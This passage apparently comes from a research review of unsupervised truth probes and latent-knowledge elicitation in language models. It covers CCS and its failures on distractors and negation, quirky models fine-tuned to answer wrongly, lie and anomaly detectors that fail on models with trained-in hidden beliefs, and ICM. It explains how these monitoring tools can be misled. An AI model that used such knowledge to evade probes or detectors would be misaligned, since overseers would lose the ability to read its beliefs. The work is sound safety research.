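Other losses can find the same direction. *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023) proposed a different loss that, at one setting, produced a probe with nearly the same weights as CCS. At another setting, the probe was more accurate than CCS.

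In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) examined what each term in the loss contributes. They used Llama-2-7B, trained every probe from 30 random starting points, and chose five datasets on which CCS worked well. The table gives average accuracies in percent at the answer token.

| Dataset | Full CCS | Confidence term only | Consistency term only |
|---|---|---|---|
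| Number comparisons | 100 | 100 | 66 |
| Spanish–English translations | 99 | 96 | 64 |
| Locations of cities | 99 | 98 | 70 |
| Amazon reviews | 93 | 94 | 67 |
| Film reviews | 87 | 81 | 60 |

The consistency term, which expresses the logical idea behind CCS, gets only 60–70% by itself. The confidence term alone does nearly as well as the full loss on most datasets and slightly better on one.

Burns and colleagues added the confidence term to stop the probe from scoring everything 0.5. Schouten and Bloem tested whether that was its only role by blocking this solution in other ways. They fixed the length of the probe's weight vector so that it could not shrink to zero, and removed the directions in which the training data do not vary. With these changes in place of the confidence term, accuracy was still between 58% and 77%.

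The confidence term must therefore have a different effect, which is to push the probe towards the top principal components of the activations. A score close to 0 or 1 requires a large projection, and a weight vector of fixed length produces large projections along directions in which the activations vary a lot. On the film reviews, probes trained on confidence alone had an average cosine similarity of more than 0.5 with the first principal component (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). Probes trained on consistency alone had almost no overlap with the top components.

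### Relative contrast consistency

The consistency term fails on its own because a direction can satisfy it without separating the two texts of a pair. Suppose the texts have the values 5 and −4 along one direction, and 0.1 and 0.1 along another. Only the first direction separates them, but the second looks more consistent because its values add up to 0.2, which is closer to 0 than the first direction's total of 1. If the activations hardly vary along a direction, every score is close to 0.5, so any two scores add up to about 1.

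Schouten and Bloem conclude that the important property is *relative* contrast consistency, meaning that the sum of the two values should be small compared with the values themselves. The confidence term achieves this only roughly. It steers the probe away from low-variance directions, but it always favours high variance, even when the feature that separates the pairs is less prominent.

They therefore replaced the loss with an eigenproblem, a standard calculation in linear algebra. Let the rows of the matrix *X*⁺ be the centred activations of the "Yes" texts, and let the rows of *X*⁻ be those of the matching "No" texts. One of their two versions is equivalent to finding directions *v* and numbers λ for which

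−(*X*⁺ᵀ*X*⁻ + *X*⁻ᵀ*X*⁺)*v* = λ*v*.

Each solution *v* is an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ. If *v* has length 1, its eigenvalue equals −2 times the sum, over all pairs, of the product of the "Yes" and "No" texts' values along *v*. A pair with the values 5 and −4 adds 40 to the eigenvalue, and a pair with 0.1 and 0.1 subtracts 0.02. A large eigenvalue means the two texts in a pair tend to have large values of opposite sign. The second version divides by the variance instead of subtracting it, and gave mostly similar results.

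The calculation has no random starting point, and it returns a ranked set of perpendicular directions, whereas CCS returns only one. On datasets where CCS was reliable, it matched CCS almost exactly. On the others, it scored between the best and worst CCS runs. On SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, CCS ranged from 49% to 90% depending on the starting point, and this calculation scored 82%.

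It also shows why PCA comes so close to CCS, and when it does not. If *a* and *b* are the values of the two texts along some direction, then

Var(*a* − *b*) = Var(*a*) + Var(*b*) − 2Cov(*a*, *b*).

PCA on the differences finds the direction that maximizes this whole expression. The first two terms favour directions with high variance, much as the confidence term does, and the covariance term favours opposite values. The eigenproblem keeps only the covariance term. Suppose a feature unrelated to the answer has variance 10 in each group and no covariance, so the expression equals 20. If truth has variance 4 in each group and perfectly opposite values, the expression equals 4 + 4 + 8 = 16. PCA would pick the unrelated feature, but the eigenproblem would pick truth because the unrelated feature's covariance term is zero.

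Something like this happened when Schouten and Bloem read the activations at the full stop after the answer instead of at the answer itself. For city locations, number comparisons and Amazon reviews, PCA's accuracy dropped to 51–56%, while the eigenproblem's was 93–99%. Lower principal components still held the information. The second classified the city statements with 97% accuracy and the reviews with 92%, and the fourth classified the number comparisons with 94%.

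### What the eigenvalues reveal about a dataset

If the pairs differ only in truth, and the model represents truth along one direction, the first eigenvalue should be much larger than the rest. It was for the Amazon reviews. Schouten and Bloem found eigenvalues closer in size on the datasets where CCS gave unreliable results, which suggests that those pairs differ in several features at once.

Two datasets stayed near chance at the answer token. CCS averaged 54% on RTE, another dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, and 59% on COPA, where the task is to pick the likelier cause or effect of an event. On COPA, two eigenvalues stood out, so Schouten and Bloem looked at the questions with the most extreme values along the first direction and found that it separated unpleasant events from pleasant ones. The two completions of a question often differ in sentiment as well as truth,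 and sentiment gave the stronger signal. For "The host served dinner to his guests", one option is that the guests went hungry and the other is that they were gracious. The second direction predicted the right answer 70% of the time, compared with 68% for the best of the 30 CCS runs.

Computing the eigenvalues takes no labels, so a user can detect some failures without ground truth. A flat set of eigenvalues is a sign that the pairs have not isolated one feature. But the eigenvalues do not show which direction represents truth. Schouten and Bloem recognised sentiment by reading the examples, and they needed the correct answers to see that the second direction did better. Even a single large eigenvalue does not prove that its direction represents truth, because a direction for what people believe could produce the same eigenvalue on questions that people get right.

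More varied pairs can separate features that usually go together. Schouten and Bloem wrote four sentences about each city, placing it in the right or the wrong country, with and without "not". They found three directions. The first separated true sentences from false ones, the second tracked whether the sentence would be true without the "not", and the third tracked whether the sentence contained "not". In sentences without "not", the first two properties always agree. This may be why probes trained only on such sentences did badly when Levinstein and Herrmann tested them on negated ones.

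### Information that is easy to read and hard to identify

A simple linear probe can often read truth-related information from a model's activations. Burns and colleagues' labelled probes averaged 83.7% accuracy, and they reached 78.1% even in GPT-J, whose calibrated answers were right only 56% of the time. This is encouraging for tractability, because a method could fail well before this point. Burns and colleagues note that a probe works only if the model can judge whether a text is true and does so while processing it, and that it isn't clear when both conditions hold.

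Finding the right direction is harder without labels. On GPT-J, CCS recovered little more than 40% of the labelled probe's advantage over chance. CCS also assumes that few features other than truth take opposite values on a statement and its negation. But Schouten and Bloem expect any binary feature that differs between the two texts to meet this condition, and the COPA dataset contains one. Researchers can also make CCS fail by inserting such a feature.

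These experiments are cheap to fund because the language model's weights stay fixed and the probe has only one weight per activation value plus a constant. Developing another loss function is probably not the best use of the money, because three quite different ways of choosing a direction scored within about one point of each other on the original test. Work on the pairs looks more promising, especially pairs in which the truth differs from what people believe. But someone has to know the truth to build such pairs, so they can't be built for the questions ELK is meant to address.

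## Checking whether the probe tracks truth or something more salient

CCS depends on the idea that few features besides truth take opposite values on a statement and its negation. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) proved that the CCS loss does not favour truth over any other way of dividing the questions in two. They then added distracting features to the text and found that CCS and similar methods often detected those features instead of truth.

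### Why the loss cannot single out truth

The paper's first theorem covers any property *h*(*q*) that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest. A probe that gives the "Yes" text the score *h*(*q*) and the "No" text the score 1 − *h*(*q*) has zero loss. The two scores always add up to 1, so there is no consistency loss, and one of them is always 0, so there is no confidence loss. The probe's answer to each question is then *h*(*q*).

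If four questions have the correct answers yes, no, yes and no, the word "Banana" can be added to the first two and "Shed" to the last two. A probe that tracks truth would then group the first question with the third, while a probe that tracks the added word would group it with the second.

| Question | Right answer | Added word | Truth probe ("Yes" text, "No" text) | Word probe ("Yes" text, "No" text) |
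|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Banana | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 2 | No | Banana | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 3 | Yes | Shed | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 4 | No | Shed | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |

Both probes have the lowest possible loss, but the word probe gets only the first and last questions right. Reversing its answers doesn't help, because then only the middle two are right.

The second theorem extends this to probes with scores between 0 and 1. A probe can be made to match any pattern of answers by replacing both of its scores with one minus the score wherever its answer differs from the pattern. For example, scores of 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8, which changes the probe's answer from 0.85 to 0.15. The theorem uses a corrected confidence loss, because the original rewards scores near 0 but not scores near 1. The loss for this pair is 0.02 both before and after the change. So for any probe and any pattern of answers,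 another probe gives those answers with the same loss. The uncertainty about which side of a CCS probe means "true" is the special case in which all the answers flip at once.

Neither theorem shows that training will find such a probe, or that a linear probe can express it. On the training data, though, a linear probe can express almost any pattern of answers, because GPT-J has 4,096 activation values per token and Burns and colleagues used at most 1,000 questions per dataset. Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, saw signs of this overfitting. On new questions, the loss of a CCS probe was sometimes higher than 0.2, which is what a probe gets by scoring every text 0.4. The probes often rated both texts in a pair true, or both false. Their answers were still mostly right because they tended to score the correct text higher.

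The probe that training produces therefore depends on the method's inductive bias, especially on which features are salient. A salient feature accounts for much of the variation in activations, so an unsupervised method finds it easily. Truth may be the most salient difference between the texts in a pair, but Farquhar and colleagues found no theoretical reason to expect that.

### Banana and Shed

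They tested this on three models. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and the same basic design as current chatbots. T5-11B is one of the models Burns and colleagues used, and T5-FLAN-XXL is a version of it trained further to follow instructions. They trained every CCS probe from 50 random starting points and reported all the runs, whereas Burns and colleagues had kept only the run with the lowest loss.

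In the first experiment, the task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The researchers added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. CCS, PCA and k-means (which splits the data into two clusters) had all classified the unmodified reviews well on Chinchilla, but the added words reduced their accuracy to chance (50%). PCA and k-means instead separated the "Banana" prompts from the "Shed" prompts, and a substantial number of CCS runs did so with 100% accuracy. PCA and k-means still did well when the task was to identify the topic of a text, and T5-FLAN-XXL was less affected than Chinchilla.

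The added word is the same in both texts of a pair, so it isn't obvious how a probe could use it to give them opposite scores. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* that a model may represent a combination of features along a separate direction. The value along one such direction might be high for "positive" with "Banana" and for "negative" with "Shed", and low for the other two combinations. The two texts in a pair would then have opposite values, and the added word would determine which is high. The word probe in the table shows this pattern.

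Their remedy, cluster normalisation, starts by averaging the two activations in each pair. This cancels out the answers and leaves what the texts have in common, including the added word. A clustering algorithm groups the pairs by these averages. The researchers then centre and rescale the activations of the "positive" and "negative" texts separately within each group. In a group where every text ends in "Banana", the combined direction is high for "positive" texts and low for "negative" ones, so subtracting the averages removes it. Subtracting averages over the whole dataset doesn't remove it, because the "Banana" and "Shed" texts cancel each other out in those averages.

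On Mistral-7B, cluster normalisation raised average accuracy from 53% to 77% for CCS and from 51% to 81% for PCA. A probe trained with correct labels reached 94%, so the activations still contained the sentiment of the reviews. However, Laurito and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not separate what a model knows from knowledge it simulates. A simulated belief about the answer has opposite values in the two texts, just as truth does, so it also cancels out of the averages and the clustering can't detect it.

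### Alice's opinions

Real datasets rarely contain anything like a random "Banana", so the second experiment by Farquhar and colleagues used an opinion instead. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies, then gave her opinion of the review as positive or negative at random. All the unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion well and the actual sentiment badly. One mention of her opinion was enough for Chinchilla and T5-11B, but the researchers used five for T5-FLAN-XXL, and the CCS runs were still split. They suspect that instruction training makes a model more robust, so the effect could be smaller in current chatbots, which all have this training.

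The researchers point out that the probes may have detected matching words rather than Alice's beliefs. Each text gives Alice's opinion as positive or negative and ends with "I think it is positive" or "I think it is negative", so a probe could get the same result by detecting whether the two words match. One way to tell the explanations apart would be to imply her opinion without using either word, for instance by writing that Alice walked out halfway through the film.

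The third experiment avoids the problem because Alice gives no opinion on the text being classified. The task was to choose a text's topic from two options, and half of the texts were about companies. The prompt opened with three worked examples in which Alice answered correctly about an album and wrongly about two companies. It explained that she was an anti-capitalist who avoided saying "company". On Chinchilla, almost half of the CCS runs gave the wrong answer Alice would give for companies but remained accurate on other topics, so these runs had not failed altogether. PCA and k-means mostly gave the right answers.

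This result has not proved robust. T5-FLAN-XXL stayed accurate with every method, and T5-11B's probes had mostly learned to detect whether a text was about a company. Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce the effect on three models, getting high accuracy from CCS both with and without cluster normalisation. The experimental evidence that probes pick up *simulated beliefs* therefore consists of one result with a simpler explanation and another that was clear in only one model. The evidence that they pick up salient features of some kind is much stronger.

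### Wording and agreement

The fourth experiment added no distraction and used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. On Chinchilla, the unsupervised methods did poorly with a plain prompt and better when the prompt asked for literal, carefully researched answers, whether or not it also attributed those answers to a fictional Professor Smith. Wording made a less consistent difference in the other two models. Farquhar and colleagues argue that these instructions wouldn't matter if the methods were detecting knowledge. The instructions could matter even then, because they may lead the model to work out whether an answer is true when it otherwise would not. Either way, users can't find out which wording works best without already having the right answers.

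The researchers also found that CCS and PCA agreed more often than two independent methods of the same accuracy would, and took this as a sign that the consistency requirement does little. However, two methods that both tracked the model's knowledge would also agree more often than independent methods, because both would be wrong wherever the model was. Schouten and Bloem's experiments with separate loss terms are better evidence for the same conclusion.

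### Sentences with "not"

Probes can also fail without any added distraction. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested probes on Meta's LLaMA 30b. Probes trained on labelled data with few negations were only 37–41% accurate on negated scientific facts.

Random guessing would score 50% on the negated sentences. A probe that classified over 80% of the original sentences correctly, but gave the same answers when "not" was added, would score under 20%. These probes scored between those two levels, as if "not" often had no effect on their answers. Even when the training data included negated sentences about companies, they scored only 53–60%.

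Levinstein and Herrmann also trained CCS on pairs made of a sentence and its negation. The probes reached a very low loss, but their accuracy was only 50–57%. At the last layer, the probe gave sentences without "not" an average score of 0.97 and sentences with it an average of 0.04. It had learned to detect negation, even though normalising the two groups separately is supposed to prevent this. Four layers earlier, the pattern was even stronger. At a still earlier layer, accuracy was 50% and the averages were 0.39 and 0.60, so the probe had found some other feature.

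These figures come from probes with a hidden layer of 100 units. Such a probe can use differences that remain after the two groups are given the same average more easily than a linear probe can. But Levinstein and Herrmann found similar results with a variety of set-ups. Schouten and Bloem later found a direction in Llama-2-7B that separated true from false sentences, both with and without "not", so this failure does not show that language models lack such a direction.

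Levinstein and Herrmann expect that better normalisation could keep CCS from finding negation. Their main objection, that coherence does not single out truth, would remain. For any sentence *x* and property *P*,

Pr(*x* is true and has *P*) + Pr(*x* is false or lacks *P*) = 1.

A probe can satisfy the consistency requirement exactly while tracking a property other than truth, such as whether a sentence is commonly believed. It can give the sentence the probability that it is commonly believed, and give its negation the probability that the sentence is not, so the two sum to one. Adding more rules would eliminate some of these properties, but Levinstein and Herrmann think such rules would not come close to isolating truth.

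### How many truth-like features there are

Burns accepted that a model might represent other truth-like features, such as what a person would say. He expected few enough of them that researchers could find them all and then work out which one was the model's own belief. For a superhuman model, he proposed using questions that no person could answer. A feature for human opinion should give probabilities near 50% on these questions, while one for the model's belief should give probabilities near 0% or 100%. He guessed that choosing the right feature would take one to three bits of information, or the answers to one to three yes-no questions, and thought ten bits would also be manageable.

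Roger looked for rival features by running CCS repeatedly on UnifiedQA and GPT-J, requiring each new direction to be perpendicular to the earlier ones. On most of the datasets, at least 20 directions had similar accuracy. When the probe was trained on all the datasets together, removing the first direction lowered accuracy on UnifiedQA only from 92% to 91%. Combinations of these directions often worked as well, so Roger estimated that choosing among them would take at least 20 bits of information.

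One of the CCS paper's authors replied that 20 directions need not be 20 different features. If true and false texts form two well-separated clusters, many different planes can separate them and give almost the same answers. The author also cited another experiment, in which Roger removed the direction from the average false text to the average true text. The accuracy of both CCS and probes trained with labels then fell to about 50%, which might suggest a single underlying feature. But another commenter got the same result with artificial data that had two separate predictive dimensions, so the experiment is weak evidence either way.

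Roger's accuracy figures can't show whether a probe tracks the truth or what people believe. Two probes that each answer 92% of questions correctly must agree on at least 84% of them, even if they track different things. Standard sets of film reviews and topic labels also contain few questions on which the truth differs from what people believe.

Farquhar and colleagues disagree with Burns's view that there will be few candidates. They expect a model trained on internet text to benefit from representing the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people, among others. Each group's or person's beliefs would be roughly consistent with one another, so extra consistency rules would not eliminate them.

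The disagreement is partly about what a model represents when a text mentions no specific person. Burns thought a model would gain little from computing whether Bill Gates believed a statement unless the prompt mentioned him. The Alice experiments don't test this, since every prompt that produced the effect introduced Alice. A better test would use neutral questions on which large groups are known to disagree, and check whether a separate direction predicts each group's answers.

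Roger's experiments also produced evidence for CCS. A single probe trained on all the datasets was about as accurate as separate probes, so CCS had found something the tasks had in common. But random directions averaged 75% accuracy on some of the easy datasets, partly because the method lets researchers decide afterwards which side of a direction counts as true and choose the one that scores better. The CCS author answered that going from 75% to 95% still removes four-fifths of the errors. Both points are right, and a probe's accuracy is more informative when researchers report it alongside the accuracy of random directions.

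### Whether the direction survives a change of context

A truth direction is much more useful if it still works when the surrounding text changes. Roger tested this by adding short phrases to the end of the contrast pairs. On GPT-J's last layer, adding "That's right!" made CCS much less accurate, although a probe trained with labels still worked. CCS did better on activations from eight layers earlier. Roger speculated that the last layer mainly keeps information that helps predict the next word. The phrases made no difference on UnifiedQA.

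In 2025, Schouten and Bloem compared CCS probes in Llama-2-7B at the answer and at the full stop after it. Moving to the full stop lowered average accuracy on number comparisons from 100% to 91% and on COPA from 59% to 48%, but raised it on SNLI from 71% to 85%. They trained new probes at each position, so these results suggest that position affects how easy truth is to find, but don't show that the direction representing truth changes.

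A harder test is to change whether the model is supposed to tell the truth. Mallen and colleagues trained models to give false answers in some contexts and found that probes fitted to truthful examples also worked on untruthful ones, at least in the models' middle layers. This suggests that part of the representation of truth does not depend on what the model will say.

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) found less stability in lie detectors, which are meant to detect whether a model believes what it says. Across 31 models that lied because of their prompts, detectors based on activations or output probabilities did better on more capable models. The same detectors did much worse on 13 models with hidden beliefs that came from training. Success on prompted lies is therefore a poor guide to other kinds of lying, and Cooney concludes that current detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about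 a model's beliefs. These detectors are not CCS probes, however, and their failure doesn't prove that truth has no stable direction.

It can also be unclear what a test of this kind measures. Smith and Chughtai (2025) discuss models trained to misbehave only when a trigger phrase appears. Such a model might be deceiving strategically, or the phrase might set off something more like a reflex. If it is more like a reflex, there may be no contrary belief for a probe to find, so the probe's success or failure would not be good evidence about strategic deception.

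### A checklist for truth probes

Farquhar and colleagues offered their modified prompts as sanity checks for future methods. The table combines them with tests based on the other experiments. A funder could ask any project on truth probes for its results on these tests.

| Test | Pass | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the probe with random directions, choosing the "true" side in the same way | It is clearly more accurate than they are | Its accuracy is within their range |
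| Measure the CCS loss on new pairs | The loss is well below 0.2 | The loss is about 0.2 or higher |
| Train from 50 random starting points | Nearly all runs give the same answers | The runs split into groups with different answers |
| Add one of two irrelevant words at random | Answers match the word about half the time | Answers follow the word |
| State an opinion at random without using the answer words | Answers match the opinion about half the time | Answers follow the opinion |
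| Imply that a character gets one subject wrong | Accuracy on that subject holds | Accuracy falls on that subject alone |
| Negate statements on a subject not used in training | The probe's verdicts reverse | Accuracy is near or below 50% |
| Change the instructions or add a closing phrase | The verdicts stay the same | Accuracy falls, but a probe with labels still works |
| Find several accurate, perpendicular probes and compare them where truth and popular belief differ | They agree on the truth | They disagree, or agree on the popular belief |
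| Move activations along the probe's direction | Outputs that depend on the fact change to match | Outputs don't change, or only their tone does |

Each test needs to compare the unsupervised probe with one trained on correct labels and scored on new questions. If the labelled probe also fails, the activations may not contain the information, so the unsupervised method may not be the cause. Farquhar and colleagues scored their labelled probes on the training data, which can overstate their accuracy.

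The last test applies Herrmann and Levinstein's criterion of use. They had earlier illustrated why it is needed with the example of someone who forecasts share prices by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts are accurate, but the uncle doesn't believe them or use them when he invests.

A failed intervention is harder to interpret than a successful one. Schouten and Bloem distinguish the direction that best separates the activations of true and false texts from the direction in which an activation must move to change from one kind to the other. The two can differ if truth is correlated with another feature, and CCS looks for the first. Researchers should therefore also try intervening along the difference between the average true and average false activations before they conclude that the model doesn't use the information.

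Users can run some of these tests on questions that nobody can answer. They can measure the loss and compare runs from different starting points without knowing the right answers. They can also run the tests with a random word or opinion, because they know what they added. If a probe's answers follow a randomly assigned opinion, the probe has failed, whatever the right answers are. But these tests catch only the distractions that someone thinks to add, and a probe could pass all of them while tracking the beliefs of a group that no prompt mentions.

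## Adding easy labels or the model's own consistency

CCS tends to find whichever feature is most salient, so researchers have looked for other ways to steer the search toward truth. Easy-to-hard generalization trains on easy questions with known answers, in the hope that the result also works on hard, unlabelled questions. Unsupervised elicitation steers a model toward correct answers without using any labels. CCS was an early example, and newer methods look for answers that are consistent across a set of questions, not just within a single pair.

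### Models that answer wrongly for Bob

To test whether a method recovers unreported knowledge, researchers need a model that has the right answer but gives the wrong one. Mallen and colleagues made such models, which they call quirky, by fine-tuning (further training) existing models on 12 sets of yes-no questions. Each question had two labels, one correct and one from a faulty rule. In the addition problems, the faulty rule accepts a total only if its first digit is one too high. In one set of geography questions, it places a city in the Northern Hemisphere if it lies east of Greenwich. The models learned to give the correct label when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and the faulty one when the name was "Bob". The researchers fine-tuned eight base models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, separately on each dataset, which produced 96 quirky models.

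Bob's mistakes follow a pattern, so they are closer to the learnable mistakes in Friedl and colleagues' theorem than random slips would be. Each dataset also has a measure of difficulty, such as the size of the smaller number in a sum or how few people live in a city. The main experiment trains a probe on the easiest quarter of the questions in Alice's contexts and tests it on the hardest quarter in Bob's. In training, the right answer is also the answer the model is about to give, so the probe could learn either one, just as ARC's reporter could learn to translate or to simulate. Only testing in Bob's contexts shows which one the probe learned.

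Early layers carried little usable information. Probes on middle layers usually kept giving the right answer in Bob's contexts, while probes on later layers sometimes switched to Bob's answer. A user would have no labels for Bob's questions, so Mallen and colleagues chose the layer using only the training questions. They measured how far each layer's AUROC exceeded 0.5 and took the earliest layer that reached 95% of the best margin. For example, if the best layer scored 0.90, they would use the first layer that scored at least 0.88.

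They report how much of a gap each probe recovers:

gap recovered = (AUROC of the probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The floor is the score of a probe trained to predict Bob's faulty answers in Bob's contexts, and the ceiling is the score of a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's contexts. On the hard questions, the floor averaged an AUROC of 0.53 and the ceiling 0.87. The best method was logistic regression, a standard way of fitting a classifier to labels, applied to the activations of both texts in a contrast pair. It recovered 89% of the gap between floor and ceiling when only the name changed between training and testing. When the test questions were also harder, it recovered 75% of the gap, with an AUROC of 0.79.

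| Method | Training questions | Gap recovered on Bob's hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | Alice's easy ones, labelled | 75% |
| Difference in means on contrast pairs | Alice's easy ones, labelled | 72% |
| Difference in means | Alice's easy ones, labelled | 69% |
| Logistic regression | Alice's easy ones, labelled | 68% |
| CCS | Alice's easy ones | 54% |
| PCA on the differences | Alice's easy ones | 54% |
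| PCA on the differences | All questions | 36% |
| CCS | All questions | 15% |

A probe trained with correct labels in Bob's contexts recovered 98% of the gap, so the activations still contain the information when the model gives Bob's answer. The shortfall therefore comes from transferring a probe to a new context and harder questions.

Training on every question, including Bob's and the hard ones, made CCS and PCA much worse, although being able to do this is the intended advantage of an unsupervised method. Bob's questions may introduce a rival feature, since what Bob would answer also takes opposite values on the two texts of a pair. Mallen and colleagues conclude that CCS and PCA gain nothing directly from being unsupervised. In the methods' favour, they found that the probes rarely switched to Bob's answers. A CCS probe's score on Alice's easy questions also predicted its score on Bob's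 hard ones well, whereas a supervised probe could do well on the first and badly on the second. A supervised method with the same tendency might combine the advantages of both, but nobody had built one when they wrote.

Results varied considerably around these averages. The best method recovered 92% of the gap on hemispheres and on review sentiment, but only 49% on subtraction and 40% on science questions. When the wording of the questions put to Mistral 7B varied, CCS fell from 67% to about zero, while the best supervised method lost only four points. Ending every prompt with the same question about factual correctness brought CCS back up to 52%.

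Most of the quirky models came from a light form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. When all the weights were retrained instead, the share of the gap that the best method recovered fell from 76% to 69%, so knowledge may be harder to elicit when errors are trained more deeply into a model. More encouragingly, probes recovered more of the gap in more capable base models.

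### How far easy labels reach

The hard questions in these experiments involve larger sums and smaller towns, so people can still check the answers. ELK is meant for questions that may be much further in difficulty from any labeled example. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) sorted the questions of six benchmarks into ten levels of difficulty, then trained models at one level and tested them at others. Training helped less as the difference in difficulty grew, across model families and sizes. The study trained whole models rather than probes, but the same problem occurs with probes.

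*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes transferred well among simple factual tasks but poorly to harder ones, whatever the wording of the prompt. In one of the harder tasks, the model had to count how many cities in a list were in a given country. A probe trained directly on lists of two cities scored an AUROC of about 1.0, so the activations contained the answer, but probes trained on the easier tasks didn't find it. For a longer version of the task, even a probe trained on it reached only about 0.8. Easy-to-hard generalization can therefore fail either because the model has not worked out the answer or because it represents the answer differently from the answers to easy questions. On questions that nobody can label, a user can't tell which has happened.

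In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) try to get beyond the available labels by describing the evaluator in the prompt. During training, each prompt describes how reliable the feedback is. After training, the prompt describes a better evaluator than any used in training. They hope the model has latent knowledge of what such an evaluator would reward.

In their arithmetic experiment, a model had to judge whether a user's answer to a one-digit sum was right. The prompt included a numeric label for the evaluator's suggestibility, and the reward for endorsing a wrong answer rose with that number. When the label was later set to zero, a value not used in training, the model endorsed 22% of wrong answers on average, compared with 48% for a model trained without labels. That average is misleading because the model learned to use the label in six of the nine training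 runs and kept agreeing with the user in the other three.

This is weak evidence about latent knowledge. In one experiment, rejecting a wrong answer earned a reward of 1 and endorsing it earned between 0.5 and 1.5, so the truthful answer earned more for part of the range. The model therefore received some accurate feedback on the same kind of case it was tested on. The other experiment measured political even-handedness, which is more about style than knowledge. Harris and colleagues also found that the original model was more even-handed than the one they had trained on biased articles with correct labels. Even if the method worked reliably, a model could respond to the label by simulating what people imagine an ideal evaluator would say.

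### Flagging suspicious answers

If a probe can't supply the right answer, it may still help to know that the model's answer is suspect. This is the aim of mechanistic anomaly detection. Mallen and colleagues collected the scores from the probes at every layer into one vector *x* per question. They then calculated the mean μ and covariance Σ of these vectors over Alice's easy questions and measured how unusual each new question was by its Mahalanobis distance,

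√[(*x* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − μ)].

The detector measures how far the scores are from their average, adjusted for how much they normally vary, individually and together. Although its training data included no examples with Bob, the detector with the best probes distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of 0.95. It was nearly perfect on most of the datasets where the model had properly learned Bob's rule.

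The name was part of the explanation. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) pointed out in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* that every normal example contained "Alice", so a detector could do well by detecting only that "Alice" was missing. They fine-tuned new models with 16 names in place of Alice and 16 in place of Bob, then trained the detectors on four of the names replacing Alice and tested them on the other twelve. On Mistral 7B, this made detection at least as hard as before on every dataset except modular addition, and often much harder.

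The study tested many kinds of detector, and none worked across all models and tasks. One that could also use unlabelled test questions averaged 0.94 on Mistral 7B but 0.79 on Llama 3.1 8B. Outside arithmetic, average scores on the Llama model were all below 0.8, and many were close to chance. The detectors also tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets, even when they used different features of the network, so running several adds less protection than it would if they failed independently.

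The detectors picked out Bob's questions about as well when Bob's rule happened to give the right answer as when it didn't. That is consistent with the idea of flagging a different internal process, but it means a flag alone doesn't show that an answer is wrong. Johnston and colleagues think such detectors may be useful where stakes are low but are not ready for use where stakes are high. Their criticism applies less to the truth probes, because a probe that must tell true from false within Alice's questions can't use the name, which is the same in all of them.

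### Searching for labels that fit together

Internal coherence maximization (ICM) is the label-free method that beat CCS by 10 to 28 points. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, introduced it in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. ICM looks for a set of labels that the model can predict from one another, without reading the model's activations. It then uses those labels as if a person had supplied them, either as worked examples in a prompt or as fine-tuning data.

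Let *D* be a set of questions *x*ᵢ with labels *y*ᵢ. Its score is

*U*(*D*) = α · *P*(*D*) − *I*(*D*), where *P*(*D*) = Σᵢ log Pr(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ, all the other labelled questions).

*P* measures mutual predictability, which is high if the model assigns each label a high probability when given all the other labelled questions. *I* counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same sum both labelled "true". The constant α sets the balance between *P* and *I*.

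One of the paper's examples has four claims: lying is more harmless than honesty, honesty is more harmless than lying, cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and writing correct code is more harmless than cheating. Labelling only the claims that favour honesty and correct code "true" avoids contradictions, and anyone who sees three of the labels can guess the fourth from the idea of harmlessness. Labelling only the claims that favour honesty and cheating "true" also avoids contradictions, but no single idea connects the labels, so each is harder to predict. If the model gives each label a probability of 0.9 in the first case and 0.6 in the second, *P* is −0.42 and −2.04, respectively.

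ICM can't try every combination of labels, because a thousand yes-no questions have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of them. It searches step by step:

1. Pick a few questions, typically eight, label them at random and remove any contradictions.
2. Pick another question, with or without a label already. Unlabelled questions that have a logical connection to labelled ones come up much more often.
3. Show the model the other labelled questions and take whichever label it finds more probable for this one.
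4. If the new label contradicts an old one, try every consistent way of labelling the two questions and keep the one with the highest score.
5. Accept the change if the total score rises. If it falls by an amount *d*, accept the change with probability exp(−*d*/*T*), where the "temperature" *T* declines as the search goes on.
6. Repeat until every question has a label, which takes two to four visits per question on average.

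The fourth step is necessary because the score penalizes contradictions only slightly. With α at its usual starting value of 50, the two labellings in the example differ by about 81 points, while a contradictory pair lowers the score by only one or two. The fifth step lets the search undo early mistakes.

The table gives test accuracies in percent for Llama 3.1 models, with 8 billion parameters for the maths task and 70 billion for the others.

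| Task | Zero-shot | Correct labels | Human labels | ICM labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a school maths problem right? (GSM8K) | 48 | 78.1 | – | 77.0 |
| Is this answer to a question about a common misconception right? (TruthfulQA) | 60 | 92.0 | – | 90.9 |
| Which chatbot reply is more helpful and harmless? (Alpaca) | 50 | – | 65.5 | 68.0 |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | about 65 | 80.5 | – | 79.7 |

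On tasks with correct labels, ICM came within about a point of training on those labels. On Alpaca it did better than labels from individual annotators, but the answer key for that task is a majority vote of four people. A perfect simulator of human opinion would score perfectly, so the result provides little evidence about the problem ELK addresses.

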